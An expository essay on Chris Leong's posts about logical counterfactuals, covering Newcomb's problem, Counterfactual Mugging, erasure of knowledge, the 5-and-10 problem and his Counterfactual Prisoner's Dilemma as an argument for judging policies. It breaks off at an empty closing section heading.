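# Chris Leong on logical counterfactuals and the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

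## The decision problems and theories behind the debate

In decision theory, a counterfactual describes how things would have been if some fact, such as an agent's choice, had been different. Agents rely on counterfactuals whenever they weigh options, because they have to compare what would happen after each one. This comparison is odd for an agent whose behaviour follows fixed laws or a fixed program. If it weighs two options, it was always going to take one of them, and the world in which it takes the other could never have come about.

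Between 2018 and 2022, Chris Leong, who does community building for AI safety in Australia and New Zealand, wrote a series of posts about this oddity on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected discussion sites. Throughout, he asks what "if I had chosen otherwise" can mean when the choice is already fixed. The central post, *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), assumes readers know a few thought experiments and rival theories of choice.

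### Five decision problems

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2017) gives the usual numbers. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000; box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. One-boxers therefore average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Yet taking box A as well adds $1,000 whatever box B holds. In many versions the predictor is perfect and is called Omega, so one-boxers always get $1,000,000 and two-boxers always get $1,000.

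In the transparent version the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees the million and has to decide whether to leave the $1,000 behind.

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Should the agent pay once safe in the city? Yudkowsky and Soares hold that this is exactly the transparent Newcomb problem. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to the framing, or to the moral overtones of a rescue.

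In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, two agents who reason identically must each choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defected, that agent would get $1,001,000 and the other would get nothing. David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

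The fifth problem, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), matters most for Leong's later work. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns this only after the coin has landed tails, too late to make a binding promise. Nesov also specifies that Omega is honest and will never return, and that the coin is deterministic, so the agent cannot appeal to a quantum world where it landed heads.

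Two terms help with the arithmetic. A branch is one way an uncertain event could turn out, with everything that follows from it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth $0. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing.

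That last feature separates the problem from the others. The hitchhiker who pays is alive to do so, whereas the agent who pays Omega gets no benefit on the branch where she pays. LessWrong's entry on Counterfactual Mugging distinguishes "all-upside" cases from "mixed-upside" cases, where the gain goes to another possible self.

### Four ways to evaluate a choice

Leong's posts draw on causal, evidential, functional and updateless decision theory. Agents who follow them, in their usual formulations, choose as follows.

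| Problem | Causal (CDT) | Evidential (EDT) | Functional (FDT) | Updateless (UDT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Two-box | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Parfit's Hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Counterfactual Mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

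In all four theories the agent maximises expected utility, the average payoff weighted by probability. They differ over how she should imagine the world in which she acts differently, particularly what else changes along with the act.

A causal agent changes the act, lets everything the act causes change too, and holds the rest of the world still. She picks the act *a* that maximises

E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

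where V is the payoff, *x* is what she has observed, and "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's operation for setting a variable from outside, which cuts its ties to its own causes. In Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the probability that box B is full. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, because the predictor has already left and *p* is the same in both sums. So she takes both boxes. In Counterfactual Mugging she keeps her $100, since handing it over causes nothing good.

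According to LessWrong's entry, however, a causal agent would pay if Omega came back repeatedly, because paying would improve her chances in later rounds. She would also commit to paying if someone offered her the chance before the toss. The site's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* describes both causal and evidential agents as dynamically inconsistent, because they would endorse paying beforehand but refuse when the time comes.

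An evidential agent chooses the act that maximises E(V | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*), the payoff she would expect on learning that she had done *a*. In Newcomb's problem, learning that she had one-boxed would be evidence that box B is full, so she compares $990,000 with $11,000 and one-boxes. After tails, learning that she had paid Omega would tell her only that she was $100 poorer, so she refuses. If she starts Newcomb's problem certain that she will two-box, she does so, because one-boxing has probability zero and she cannot condition on it. Some philosophers have amended the theory to account for the agent's knowledge of her own inclinations, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that agents following those versions also two-box.

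Their main complaint is that evidential agents preserve too many correlations. Suppose an honest and perfect predictor finds out whether a house has termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. She sends the owner a letter only if either the house is clean and the owner will pay her $1,000 on reading it, or the house has termites and the owner will not pay. Once the letter has come, paying proves that the house is clean. An evidential agent therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

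Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed functional decision theory to win the million from Newcomb's predictor without paying this blackmailer. A functional agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best result. When she imagines a different output, she also imagines a change in whatever else depends on that calculation. Two processes that carry out the same calculation, such as a choice and an accurate prediction of it, are subjunctively dependent. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's answer. The functional agent one-boxes because Newcomb's predictor has this relation to her, and she throws the letter away because the termites do not.

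Her formula is E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)), where P stands for her beliefs and G for a graph of what depends on what. The formula no longer conditions on the observation *x*, which only determines which of her function's outputs she is choosing. With transparent boxes, she chooses her output for the input "both boxes full". If she chooses to one-box, the predictor very probably fills box B. If she chooses to two-box, the predictor very probably leaves it empty, in which case she never sees the million. Assuming that she would take both boxes if she found box B empty, the expected values are $990,010 and $11,000 respectively, so she one-boxes even though she can see the $1,000 she is leaving behind.

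Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss Counterfactual Mugging, but their formula implies that the agent should pay. She chooses her function's output for "tails, and Omega asks for $100". Omega's prediction on heads depends on that same output, and the formula keeps the heads branch, so paying scores $4,950 and refusing scores $0. This result depends on how the theory treats observations. Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, also handles predictors through a shared calculation, but its agents take account of everything they have seen so far. According to the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*, they do not pay, though LessWrong's entry on the problem describes the theory's answer as seemingly undefined.

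Updateless decision theory makes the neglect of observations its central principle. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed it, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure. Before receiving any input, the agent computes for every policy *f* the sum

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

where E ranges over the ways the world might go, M(*f*, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements *f*, and U(E) is its utility. She finds the policy *f*\* with the highest total. When an observation X arrives, she looks up *f*\*(X) and does it. (Dai's first version compared single actions; version 1.1 compares policies. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise prefer a form of their own theory that ranges over policies, though they expect the difference to matter only in some problems with several agents.)

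An agent is updateless if she chooses the policy that is best as judged before any observation and then acts on it. She is updateful if she chooses the act that is best given what she has observed, with no weight on branches that the observation rules out. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that the updateless agent has the advantage, because "do whatever looks best given what I see" is one of the policies open to her, and she will adopt it whenever it is the best one. This is correct about expectations before the coin toss, but an agent who already knows that the coin landed tails can accept it and still ask why those expectations should govern her now. According to LessWrong, nearly everyone agrees that she should commit to paying if she gets the chance beforehand, and the dispute is over what she should do if she never had that chance. Leong's Counterfactual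 Prisoner's Dilemma, which he recast in 2026 as *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, bears on that dispute.

The updateless verdict depends on the beliefs the agent starts from. If they already include the result of the toss, she refuses. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. With Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is worth more only if *p* is below about 33%, so at even odds an updateless agent should refuse. Other commenters replied that the problem stipulates Omega's presence and gives no reason to expect No-mega. That seems a fair reading of the puzzle, but the agent still needs some way to set her starting probabilities.

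### Why functional decision theory needs logical counterfactuals

If a function returns "one-box" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. Asking what would follow if it returned "two-box" on that input means supposing something that could not be true. A counterfactual that supposes a logical or mathematical falsehood is called a logical counterfactual, though philosophers tend to use the term "counterpossible". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal theorists are in a similar position, since a deterministic agent can take only one physical action. The parallel is imperfect, because we can describe a world in which someone's arm moves differently without contradiction, but not one in which the sum is different.

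In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Once an agent can prove that her function does not return "two-box", she can also prove both that she would receive a billion dollars if it did and that she would receive nothing if it did, so such conditionals are useless for comparing options.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a version of updateless decision theory defined as a search through formal proofs. The search looks for a policy that provably leads to the best outcome, and moves on to worse outcomes only if it finds none. Their example applies this search to a trivial program that always returns Low, where the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Since the program provably never returns Med, the statement "if it returned Med, the payoff would be 3" counts as proved, and the search may select Med as the best policy. The problem disappears when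 the algorithm evaluates its own choice, because a proof that it rejects some policy would lead it to adopt that policy, so no such proof exists if the proof system is consistent. The problem remains for other programs, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right way to formalise counterfactuals.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the proof search by assuming that the agent already has the graph G, which records how a change in the function's output would affect everything else. They leave open how to construct G, and call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. They consider the difficulty technical because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false. This is some evidence that the task is possible, but those mathematicians do not know which answer is contradictory, whereas an agent who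 understands her own function well enough does.

Yudkowsky and Soares rejected asking "What if I ran a different function?" as a way to avoid the impossible supposition. Newcomb's predictor modelled the agent's actual function, so the agent would also have to imagine the predictor responding as if that function had behaved differently, which brings the impossible supposition back. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who finds functional decision theory's advice in the twin and transparent-box cases "insane", is not persuaded that the theory needs such suppositions. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. That claim is contingent, because such agents are possible, even if they do not follow the theory.

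Leong's position is close to Schwarz's on this point, though he is much more sympathetic to functional decision theory's verdicts. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* he credits the theory's proponents with removing many of the inconsistencies in causal reasoning, but objects that they keep one, the assumption that f(x) = b when f(x) really equals a. He proposes replacing that assumption with fully consistent alternatives built from what someone knows about the problem.

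## Leong's account: counterfactuals come from what is known

### The Cooperation Game

Leong first linked counterfactuals to knowledge in 2018, in *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*. Two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 10; otherwise, they get nothing. Player 1 will in fact choose A. Player 2 learns either that both players will inevitably make the same choice or that Player 1 will definitely choose A.

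Player 2 picks A whichever statement she hears, so both statements are true in both cases, and the cases differ physically only in what she has heard. But the worlds she compares depend on which statement she hears. If she hears that they will choose alike, she compares both players choosing A with both choosing B. If she hears that Player 1 will choose A, she compares both choosing A with only herself choosing B. Leong concludes that logical counterfactuals have more to do with the agent's knowledge than with the physical state of the world. If Player 2 hears both statements, only A is consistent with them, so she has no alternative to compare it with.

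B pays nothing in either imagined world, so the difference does not affect her calculation. In Leong's first version, mismatched choices cost each player 10, which would have made B worth 0 after one message and −10 after the other, but he dropped this as a needless complication. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* he adds a variant in which the players hear different statements. One player then treats the other's choice as fixed, while the other treats the two choices as linked, so subjunctive dependence would hold from only one player's point of view. This cannot happen with Yudkowsky and Soares's calculators, because two devices either carry out the same calculation or they do not.

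One commenter on the 2018 post objected that the two messages describe different games, because a guarantee that the players will match removes the mismatched outcomes from the game tree. Leong could accept this, since the removal happens in Player 2's model of the game, which is where he thinks counterfactuals belong. Another commenter complained that he had assumed determinism, which is unsettled in physics. A third answered that the puzzle does not depend on physics. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow fixed rules, someone could build a computer that has an exact compressed description of the whole grid, including itself. Its programmer would still have to specify its options for it to make decisions.

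### Raw counterfactuals and decision counterfactuals

Leong constructs a "raw counterfactual" by taking a causal model of the actual world and changing whatever is necessary to get another consistent model. The agent acts differently in that model because she is a different agent with a different past. A decision counterfactual changes only the act. Suppose someone defects in a prisoner's dilemma, and we imagine her cooperating. In the decision counterfactual, up to the moment of choice she is still the kind of person who defects, and then she "magically" cooperates, as Leong puts it.

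He thinks this shortcut is usually harmless. Nobody has the data to rewrite an agent's whole history, and in most problems doing so wouldn't change the answer. The shortcut fails when a consistent past would differ in a way that affects the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who makes the other choice must have had a different earlier self, and the predictor based her prediction on that self. Once the prediction changes too, one-boxers win more money than two-boxers. Both fit the description of the problem, so an outside observer can compare them.

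Leong applies the same idea to functional decision theory. To consider the agent's function f returning *b* on input *x* when it does not, he looks for another function f′ that does, and substitutes it for f in the agent and in everything subjunctively linked to her. He contrasts this with "paraconsistent" methods, which falsely suppose that f itself returns *b* on *x* and try to block the absurd conclusions that follow.

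Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that when mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. A functional agent who reasoned this way could prove anything about either choice. Her probabilities would also become incoherent, because she would be certain both of elementary arithmetic and of a hypothesis that it rules out. Leong's f′ avoids both problems, and so does Schwarz's own suggestion that she suppose she is a different kind of agent. But Schwarz also denies that such comparisons should guide her, and making the counterfactuals consistent doesn't answer that objection. He argues that someone already facing a blackmailer cannot choose not to be blackmailed, however rarely other kinds of agent get into that position.

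It also leaves open which f′ to use. Leong requires only "certain as of yet unstated similarities to f", and neither his post nor his replies to commenters state them. Many functions return *b* on *x* but differ on other inputs. Schwarz raises the same difficulty for functional decision theory. Suppose the theory outputs B in one problem and B′ in another. When the agent supposes that it outputs A in the first, can she hold its output in the second fixed? If she cannot, she may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Leong could pick the function that differs from f on *x* alone. This would be consistent but would describe an agent who always reasons one way and makes a single unexplained exception, which is uncomfortably close to the magical cooperator.

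A later proposal for a "pragmatic" functional decision theory gives up logical counterfactuals. Its agent treats another process as linked to her only if she can establish that it behaves as she does, up to a relabelling of inputs and outputs, and she can gain from the link. This test would help Leong decide where to substitute f′, but not which f′ to use.

### Erasure in the transparent Newcomb problem

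Leong's basic rule is to list the raw counterfactuals consistent with what is known and pick the one with the highest utility. The rule doesn't help when only one counterfactual is on the list. If the predictor is perfect and the agent can see the million, she must be about to one-box, and the only literal answer to "What should she do?" is that she should do the one thing she can do. Leong thinks such cases are common, because knowing that an agent maximises utility is enough to determine what she will do, unless two options tie.

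For these cases he amends his 2018 position. Counterfactuals may now depend on an imagined state of knowledge, from which he has erased something. In the transparent problem he proceeds as follows:

1. Erase the information about which choice the agent will make.
2. Erase the sight of the million too, because it reveals her choice.
3. List the agents who fit what remains. One-boxers see the million and receive it. Two-boxers see an empty box and receive $1,000.
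4. Compare the payoffs, and endorse one-boxing.

The second step changes whose payoff counts, from an agent who sees a million to whoever reaches the end of the problem, regardless of what she saw. Much of the argument depends on this change, which Leong calls natural but a causal theorist would reject. It also looks like updateless reasoning. When a commenter asked how it differed, Leong answered that updateless decision theory has to be given the links between choices, and that he was trying to work out where those links come from.

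Leong's argument for erasing any information depends on the predictor being perfect. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, a two-boxer can see a full box. Both choices are then consistent with what the agent sees, and two-boxing pays $1,001,000 while one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so the basic rule, taken literally, favours two-boxing. Leong could still erase the observation of the million, but he would need a reason other than consistency.

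### Inputs that describe impossible situations

The third step has a further difficulty, because the predictor has to work out what a two-boxer would do in front of a full box, and no two-boxer can ever be there. Leong had already addressed this problem in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018), using Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver who predicts perfectly never gives a lift to someone who would not pay, so an agent who never pays cannot be in town. Supposing that she is there creates a contradiction, from which anything follows.

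Leong considers two fixes and rejects both. The first gives the driver a tiny error rate by having her draw a number from 1 to 10,000 and pick up everyone if it is 1. We can then easily imagine a never-payer in town, but an agent may reasonably want to treat a perfect driver differently from a nearly perfect one. The second has the driver predict whether it is logically coherent for the agent to be in town. But Leong cannot see what it would mean for an agent to commit to not paying in an impossible situation, since all contradictory situations are logically equivalent.

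His solution is to separate a situation from the observations that represent it. A hitchhiker might first observe that she is in the desert and later that she is in town. A procedure F converts these observations, *o*, into a number that stands for a kind of world, and her decision algorithm *d* converts the number into an act. An algorithm for never paying returns "don't pay" given the number for "town", even though no consistent world contains a never-payer who receives that number. Leong therefore defines the driver's prediction as *d*(F(*o*)), where *d* is the never-payer's algorithm and *o* is the observations of an agent who could be in town, such as one who always pays. With his payoffs, the agent who always pays loses 50, and the never-payer stays in the desert and loses 1,000,000.

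Leong sums this up by saying it is meaningless to ask what an agent would do in an impossible situation, but meaningful to ask how she would respond to an impossible input. A commenter found this misleading, because working out the response to the input is a way of reasoning about the situation. Leong replied that an agent working directly with impossible situations would have to respond to all of them identically, even across unrelated problems, while an agent working with representations can tell them apart.

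After rereading the description of updateless decision theory, Leong added a note to the post saying that the theory already does something very similar. Its policies include entries for observations the agent could not make without contradiction. He thought his main contribution was to examine this neglected part of the theory. He also hoped to extend the method to questions such as "What if the 1000th digit of pi were even?", but conceded that it gives few hints about how to answer them.

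### The agent and her simulation

One LessWrong contributor who liked raw counterfactuals saw no need for erasure. The contributor suggested that an agent who sees a full box can keep that observation if she accepts that she may be inside Omega's simulation. A two-boxer could then see a full box, because her simulated self would be seeing it.

Leong had already answered a version of this, saying that Omega might predict the choice through high-level reasoning, without running a complete simulation. In late 2019 he added that an accurate simulation has to match only the agent's decisions. The simulation could have the opposite goals but be so irrational that it made the same choices. A commenter replied that no sharp line separates a person from a simulation, since a person's neurons could be replaced with machines one at a time, and that decision theory therefore cannot have different rules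 for the two. Leong accepted that some simulations might be the agent, but not that all of them are.

Another commenter wrote a short Haskell program to show that two-boxing in the transparent problem is a consistent outcome. A predictor can run a two-boxer on a simulated full box, see what she does, and leave the real box empty. Leong did not dispute the code, but he wanted its author to justify it as a translation of the problem. In the usual wording you see a full box, whereas the program requires only that you or a simulation of you sees one. He agreed with that reinterpretation but objected to glossing over it. His own treatment of the hitchhiker also runs an agent on an input she could never really receive, so the two differ very little on the mathematics.

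### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent may take either $5 or $10 from a table. She knows her own source code, and she decides by searching for proofs about what each act would pay. Obviously she should take the $10, but some agents of this kind can talk themselves out of it. Let S be the statement:

If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0.

Suppose her program looks for a proof of S and takes the $5 if it finds one. A proof of S would then make S true. She would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half would hold, and the second half would hold because classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its "if" clause is false. The agent can follow this reasoning herself, so she can prove that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. A proof of S therefore exists, and with enough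 time to search, she finds it and takes the $5 instead of the $10. Such a proof is called spurious because the $0 in it reflects only the fact that she does not take the $10.

Designers have two common remedies. In epsilon exploration, the agent takes each act at random with some tiny probability, so neither "if" clause is certain to be false. Under the chicken rule, the agent immediately takes any act that it proves it will not take, so a reliable proof system can never prove that the agent will not take a given act.

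Leong's remedy is for the agent to forget more about herself. If she remembers that she maximises utility, $10 is the only choice consistent with what she knows. So she forgets everything except that she takes the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 otherwise. Her expected payoff is

5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*

which is highest when *p* is 0. Every value of *p* describes a possible agent, so she never has to reason from a contradiction.

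A commenter argued that the designer must write a program that takes the $10 through reasoning that would also work elsewhere, and that any program she writes will know its own code and face a fully specified universe. An outside observer who erases information can confirm that $10 is better, which nobody doubted, but the designer still has no program. Leong accepted much of this. He wanted to understand first how an outside observer could judge whether an agent had made a good decision, and to turn later to agents who reason about themselves. He also described the chicken rule as a trick for acting as though one had forgotten something without actually forgetting it. The comparison is suggestive, but he does not show that the rule and erasure always give the same result.

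### When one choice leads to another

Erasing everything about the agent's decisions causes trouble if she has another decision to make later. Leong extends the transparent problem so that one-boxers go on to choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while two-boxers choose between $0 and $10 million. The possible totals are:

| First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
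| One-box | $2,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Two-box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | $10 million | $10,001,000 |

If the observer erases everything about how the agent decides, neither one-boxing nor two-boxing has a single payoff any more. A two-boxer does far worse than any one-boxer if they make the second choice carelessly, but far better if they make it sensibly. The observer could keep the information that the agent maximises utility, which settles the second choice, but this also settles the first, leaving nothing to compare.

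Leong's solution is to evaluate policies that cover all three decisions: the first choice, the choice after one-boxing and the choice after two-boxing. Each policy has one total payoff, so the observer can safely forget that the agent maximises utility. The best policy is to two-box and then take the $10 million.

### Which assumption to give up

All these examples rely on somebody knowing what to erase. Leong offers some guidance, but his guidance doesn't determine which erasure to choose. He wants to forget specific information that does not affect the outcome, rather than add noise to the whole model. He expects the method to work at least where rewards depend only on an agent's actual or predicted outputs, and not, for example, where someone rewards agents for picking the first option in alphabetical order and punishes everyone else. If no erasure yields consistent alternatives, he denies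 that there is a decision problem.

The commenter who had raised the designer's problem said that forgetting "has so many free parameters" that it hardly simplified matters, and preferred to let agents consider acts that contradict what they know. For example, if Omega serves only meals that it predicts the guest will eat, a guest who dislikes pudding should refuse it, even though she can infer from being served it that she will eat it. If she is disposed to refuse it, Omega never serves it. Leong objected that nothing determines which contradictory acts count as options. The commenter answered that a decision algorithm comes with a list of possible outputs, and that the hard part is working out their consequences.

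Leong compared his free parameters to those of deontology or virtue ethics, and said that even a method people had to apply by hand would expose the assumptions behind their intuitions. He also admitted that he had "not spent much time thinking about" how to decide what to forget. This is a large gap, because his post treats knowing what to erase as the essence of logical counterfactuals.

The idea had a modest influence. Shah (2019) mentioned the post in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, and John Wentworth credited Leong in *How to Throw Away Information* (2019), which offers a way to formalise forgetting. Wentworth imagines observing two coin flips, each 0 or 1, and wanting to discard everything they reveal about their sum. A fixed rule for updating would have to discard both results, but a randomised rule can keep some information. It records which coin showed 1 if the coins differ, and picks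 one of the two coins at random to record if they match. The record gives no information about the sum but preserves half a bit on average, which is the most possible because the flips contain two bits and the sum accounts for one and a half. Commenters showed that such an ideal record does not always exist when the quantity to be forgotten is not itself observed. Wentworth also found that there can be several equally good records. His method starts from a decision about what to forget, which Leong had left open.

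A later LessWrong proposal does without erasure by allowing any logical counterfactual that the agent does not explicitly know to be false. For example, she may suppose that 3871 is prime until she factorises it. This is close to Leong's position in the Cooperation Game, and it suits an agent who is still deliberating. But once she knows her decision, the proposal no longer allows the alternatives, and Leong introduced erasure to handle such cases.

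Leong grew dissatisfied with the term. In November 2019 he wrote that it had always felt "kind of shaky" to forget having seen the full box. He listed three assumptions that a two-boxer cannot satisfy together: she sees the million, the predictor supplies it only if it predicts that she will one-box, and the predictor is perfect. At least one must be dropped or weakened. Leong weakened the first to say that the agent either sees a full box or is simulated seeing one. She may actually see a full box and one-box, or see an empty one and take either one box or both, because the predictor predicts only her response to a full box. One-boxing in response to a full box is still the better choice.

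The choice among the three matters because, if Leong had relaxed the predictor's perfection and kept the sight of the million, a two-boxer could have received $1,001,000. He wrote that social convention, not mathematics, makes it natural to relax the first assumption.

Two days later he traced part of the convention to wording. "The first box always contains $1000" seems to cover every counterfactual world, while "The first box contains $1000" might describe only the actual one. People usually take the rules of a game to hold whatever the player does. If someone says that a box contains either nothing or a million, and that in this case it contains a million, the first statement sounds like a rule and the second like a fact about one world. On this reading, the predictor is accurate in every counterfactual world, but the box need not be full in all of them. Leong recognised that this counted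 against erasure, since the wording may already settle what can vary, or may be ambiguous.

He also saw that it is odd for the quality of a decision to depend on convention, and promised to return to the point.

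## The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma and the case for judging policies

In December 2019 Leong turned from how to construct counterfactuals to why an agent should care about them. He asked LessWrong readers why anyone should pay in Counterfactual Mugging, where Omega asks the agent for $100 after a coin lands tails, and would have given her $10,000 on heads if it predicted that she would pay on tails. He leaned towards paying but could not justify it. Someone who refuses accepts that her refusal would have cost her $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but denies that this matters now that it has landed tails. Pointing to the $10,000 again therefore doesn't answer her objection.

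The usual justifications for paying did not satisfy Leong. Many people say that the agent would have committed to paying if she had known about the coin in advance, but she didn't know and made no commitment. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who acts as if she had committed to one-boxing turns out to have been committed in effect, and she gets the million. But if she acts as if she had made no commitment after the coin lands tails, she is right, and she keeps her $100. Yudkowsky's principle that rational agents should win doesn't resolve this, because an agent who refuses to pay can claim to have won. An agent might pay because she cares about her counterfactual selves, but Leong saw no reason she had to.

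One commenter replied that people study decision theory to guide choices they have yet to make, and that from this standpoint paying is best on average. Leong called the argument circular because the average includes the heads branch, and whether that branch is relevant was the point in dispute. The commenter answered that Leong was assuming the updateful view. Leong agreed that he had treated it as the default, since most people start there. He said he wanted an argument that could persuade someone who held that view.

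He then asked what was wrong with a consistent agent who didn't care about her counterfactual selves. A LessWrong contributor called cousin_it answered with a symmetric version of the problem, which Leong had thought of independently that morning. Leong published it as the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The four policies

Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks her for $100 whatever the result. After heads, it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on being told that the coin had landed tails. After tails, it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on being told heads. Omega makes its prediction before she decides. She has four possible policies:

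| Policy | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |

Suppose she sees heads. If she would have paid on tails, she ends up with $9,900 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses. If she would have refused on tails, she loses $100 if she pays and gets nothing if she refuses. Either way, refusing leaves her $100 better off, and the same is true if she sees tails. Yet she gets $9,900 however the coin lands if she always pays, and nothing if she always refuses. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma between the agent who sees heads and the agent who sees tails.

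In Counterfactual Mugging, paying is a gamble that is worthwhile only if the prior probability of heads was above about 1%. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, always paying beats always refusing whatever the odds of the coin. Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, calls such cases "all-upside" in *Two Types of Updatelessness*.

Always paying is worth more on average than always refusing as long as Omega is right with a probability above 50.5%, though the agent is guaranteed a gain only if Omega is perfect. She must also be unable to tell the real toss from one that Omega imagines. A commenter pointed out that if Omega modelled the other result crudely, with a coin that gained spin from nowhere, an agent who noticed this could pay only inside Omega's model and collect the full $10,000.

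### From acts to policies

Leong's argument has five steps:

1. Someone who refuses in Counterfactual Mugging holds that, once she has seen how the coin landed, only worlds in which it landed that way should count.
2. The agent who sees heads and the agent who would have seen tails make different observations, so neither choice logically fixes the other.
3. Refusing is therefore $100 better after heads and $100 better after tails, and she refuses after both.
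4. Omega predicts this and she gets nothing, although always paying would have given her $9,900 after either result.
5. Judging the two acts separately cannot remove this loss, so she should judge policies.

Leong considered judging individual acts in general, with an exception for cases like this one. He dismissed this as "an unprincipled fudge" but admitted that he had no solid argument against it. He then applied his conclusion to Counterfactual Mugging, where he thought the symmetry of the coin makes paying the natural choice for anyone who judges policies and has a reasonable attitude to risk.

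This last step is the weakest. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, always paying beats always refusing whatever the result, so nobody has to weigh a loss on one branch against a gain on another, as Counterfactual Mugging requires. Demski observes that some decision theories, such as the earlier proposal asymptotic decision theory, handle cases where paying is better on every branch but don't pay in the mugging. Leong acknowledged that the dilemma does not fully justify averaging over branches, but he saw no obvious halfway position.

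One commenter suggested reducing the weight of the branches that an observation rules out instead of setting it to zero. Even a small weight would be enough to make the agent pay in the mugging. At 2%, the $10,000 she would have received on heads counts as $200. The commenter offered this only as a possible position and didn't argue for it.

### Principle F and the link between the two choices

The main objection to Leong's argument came from a commenter who agreed that the agent should pay in the dilemma but thought this had no bearing on Counterfactual Mugging. In the dilemma, the agent can pay for selfish reasons. She reasons the same way whichever result she sees, so if she pays after heads, Omega will have predicted that she would pay after tails, and she receives $10,000 in the real world. The commenter compared her to one of two exact copies in rooms with different-coloured walls.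 The wall colour, like the coin result, doesn't affect what they decide. In Counterfactual Mugging, paying would benefit only a self who does not exist, so the commenter thought an agent could consistently pay in the dilemma and refuse in the mugging.

In reply, Leong tried to state exactly what the refuser assumes. Under his Principle F, if the agent knows some fact F before she decides, F must be true in every counterfactual she considers. After heads, she can therefore consider only worlds where the coin landed heads. The principle leaves open what she would have done on tails, and whether Omega pays her depends on that. To conclude that she refuses, Leong has to add that her choice on heads could change while her choice on tails stayed the same, which he recognised as a separate assumption.

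He defended it with erasure. If the agent forgets how she makes decisions, she can imagine paying after one result and refusing after the other. But under Principle F she must not forget what she knows. If she knows she will make the same choice in both cases, that must be true in every world she considers, and in those worlds paying gets her $9,900 and refusing gets her nothing. So an agent who follows Principle F and understands herself well enough will pay. She loses money only if she doesn't know that her choices match, or ignores that fact.

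Demski made a related point in a comment on Leong's *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020). Leong had written that an agent who decides updatefully gets nothing. Demski replied that this is true for classical causal decision theory, but an evidential agent gets $9,900 if she believes that her two choices are correlated enough. Paying after heads only has to raise the probability that she would have paid after tails by more than one percentage point to be worth the $100. Since an evidential agent is updateful, the dilemma cannot refute updateful choice in general. Leong accepted the point and said that he should perhaps have been clearer about what he was comparing.

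### Leong's concessions and the $200 variant

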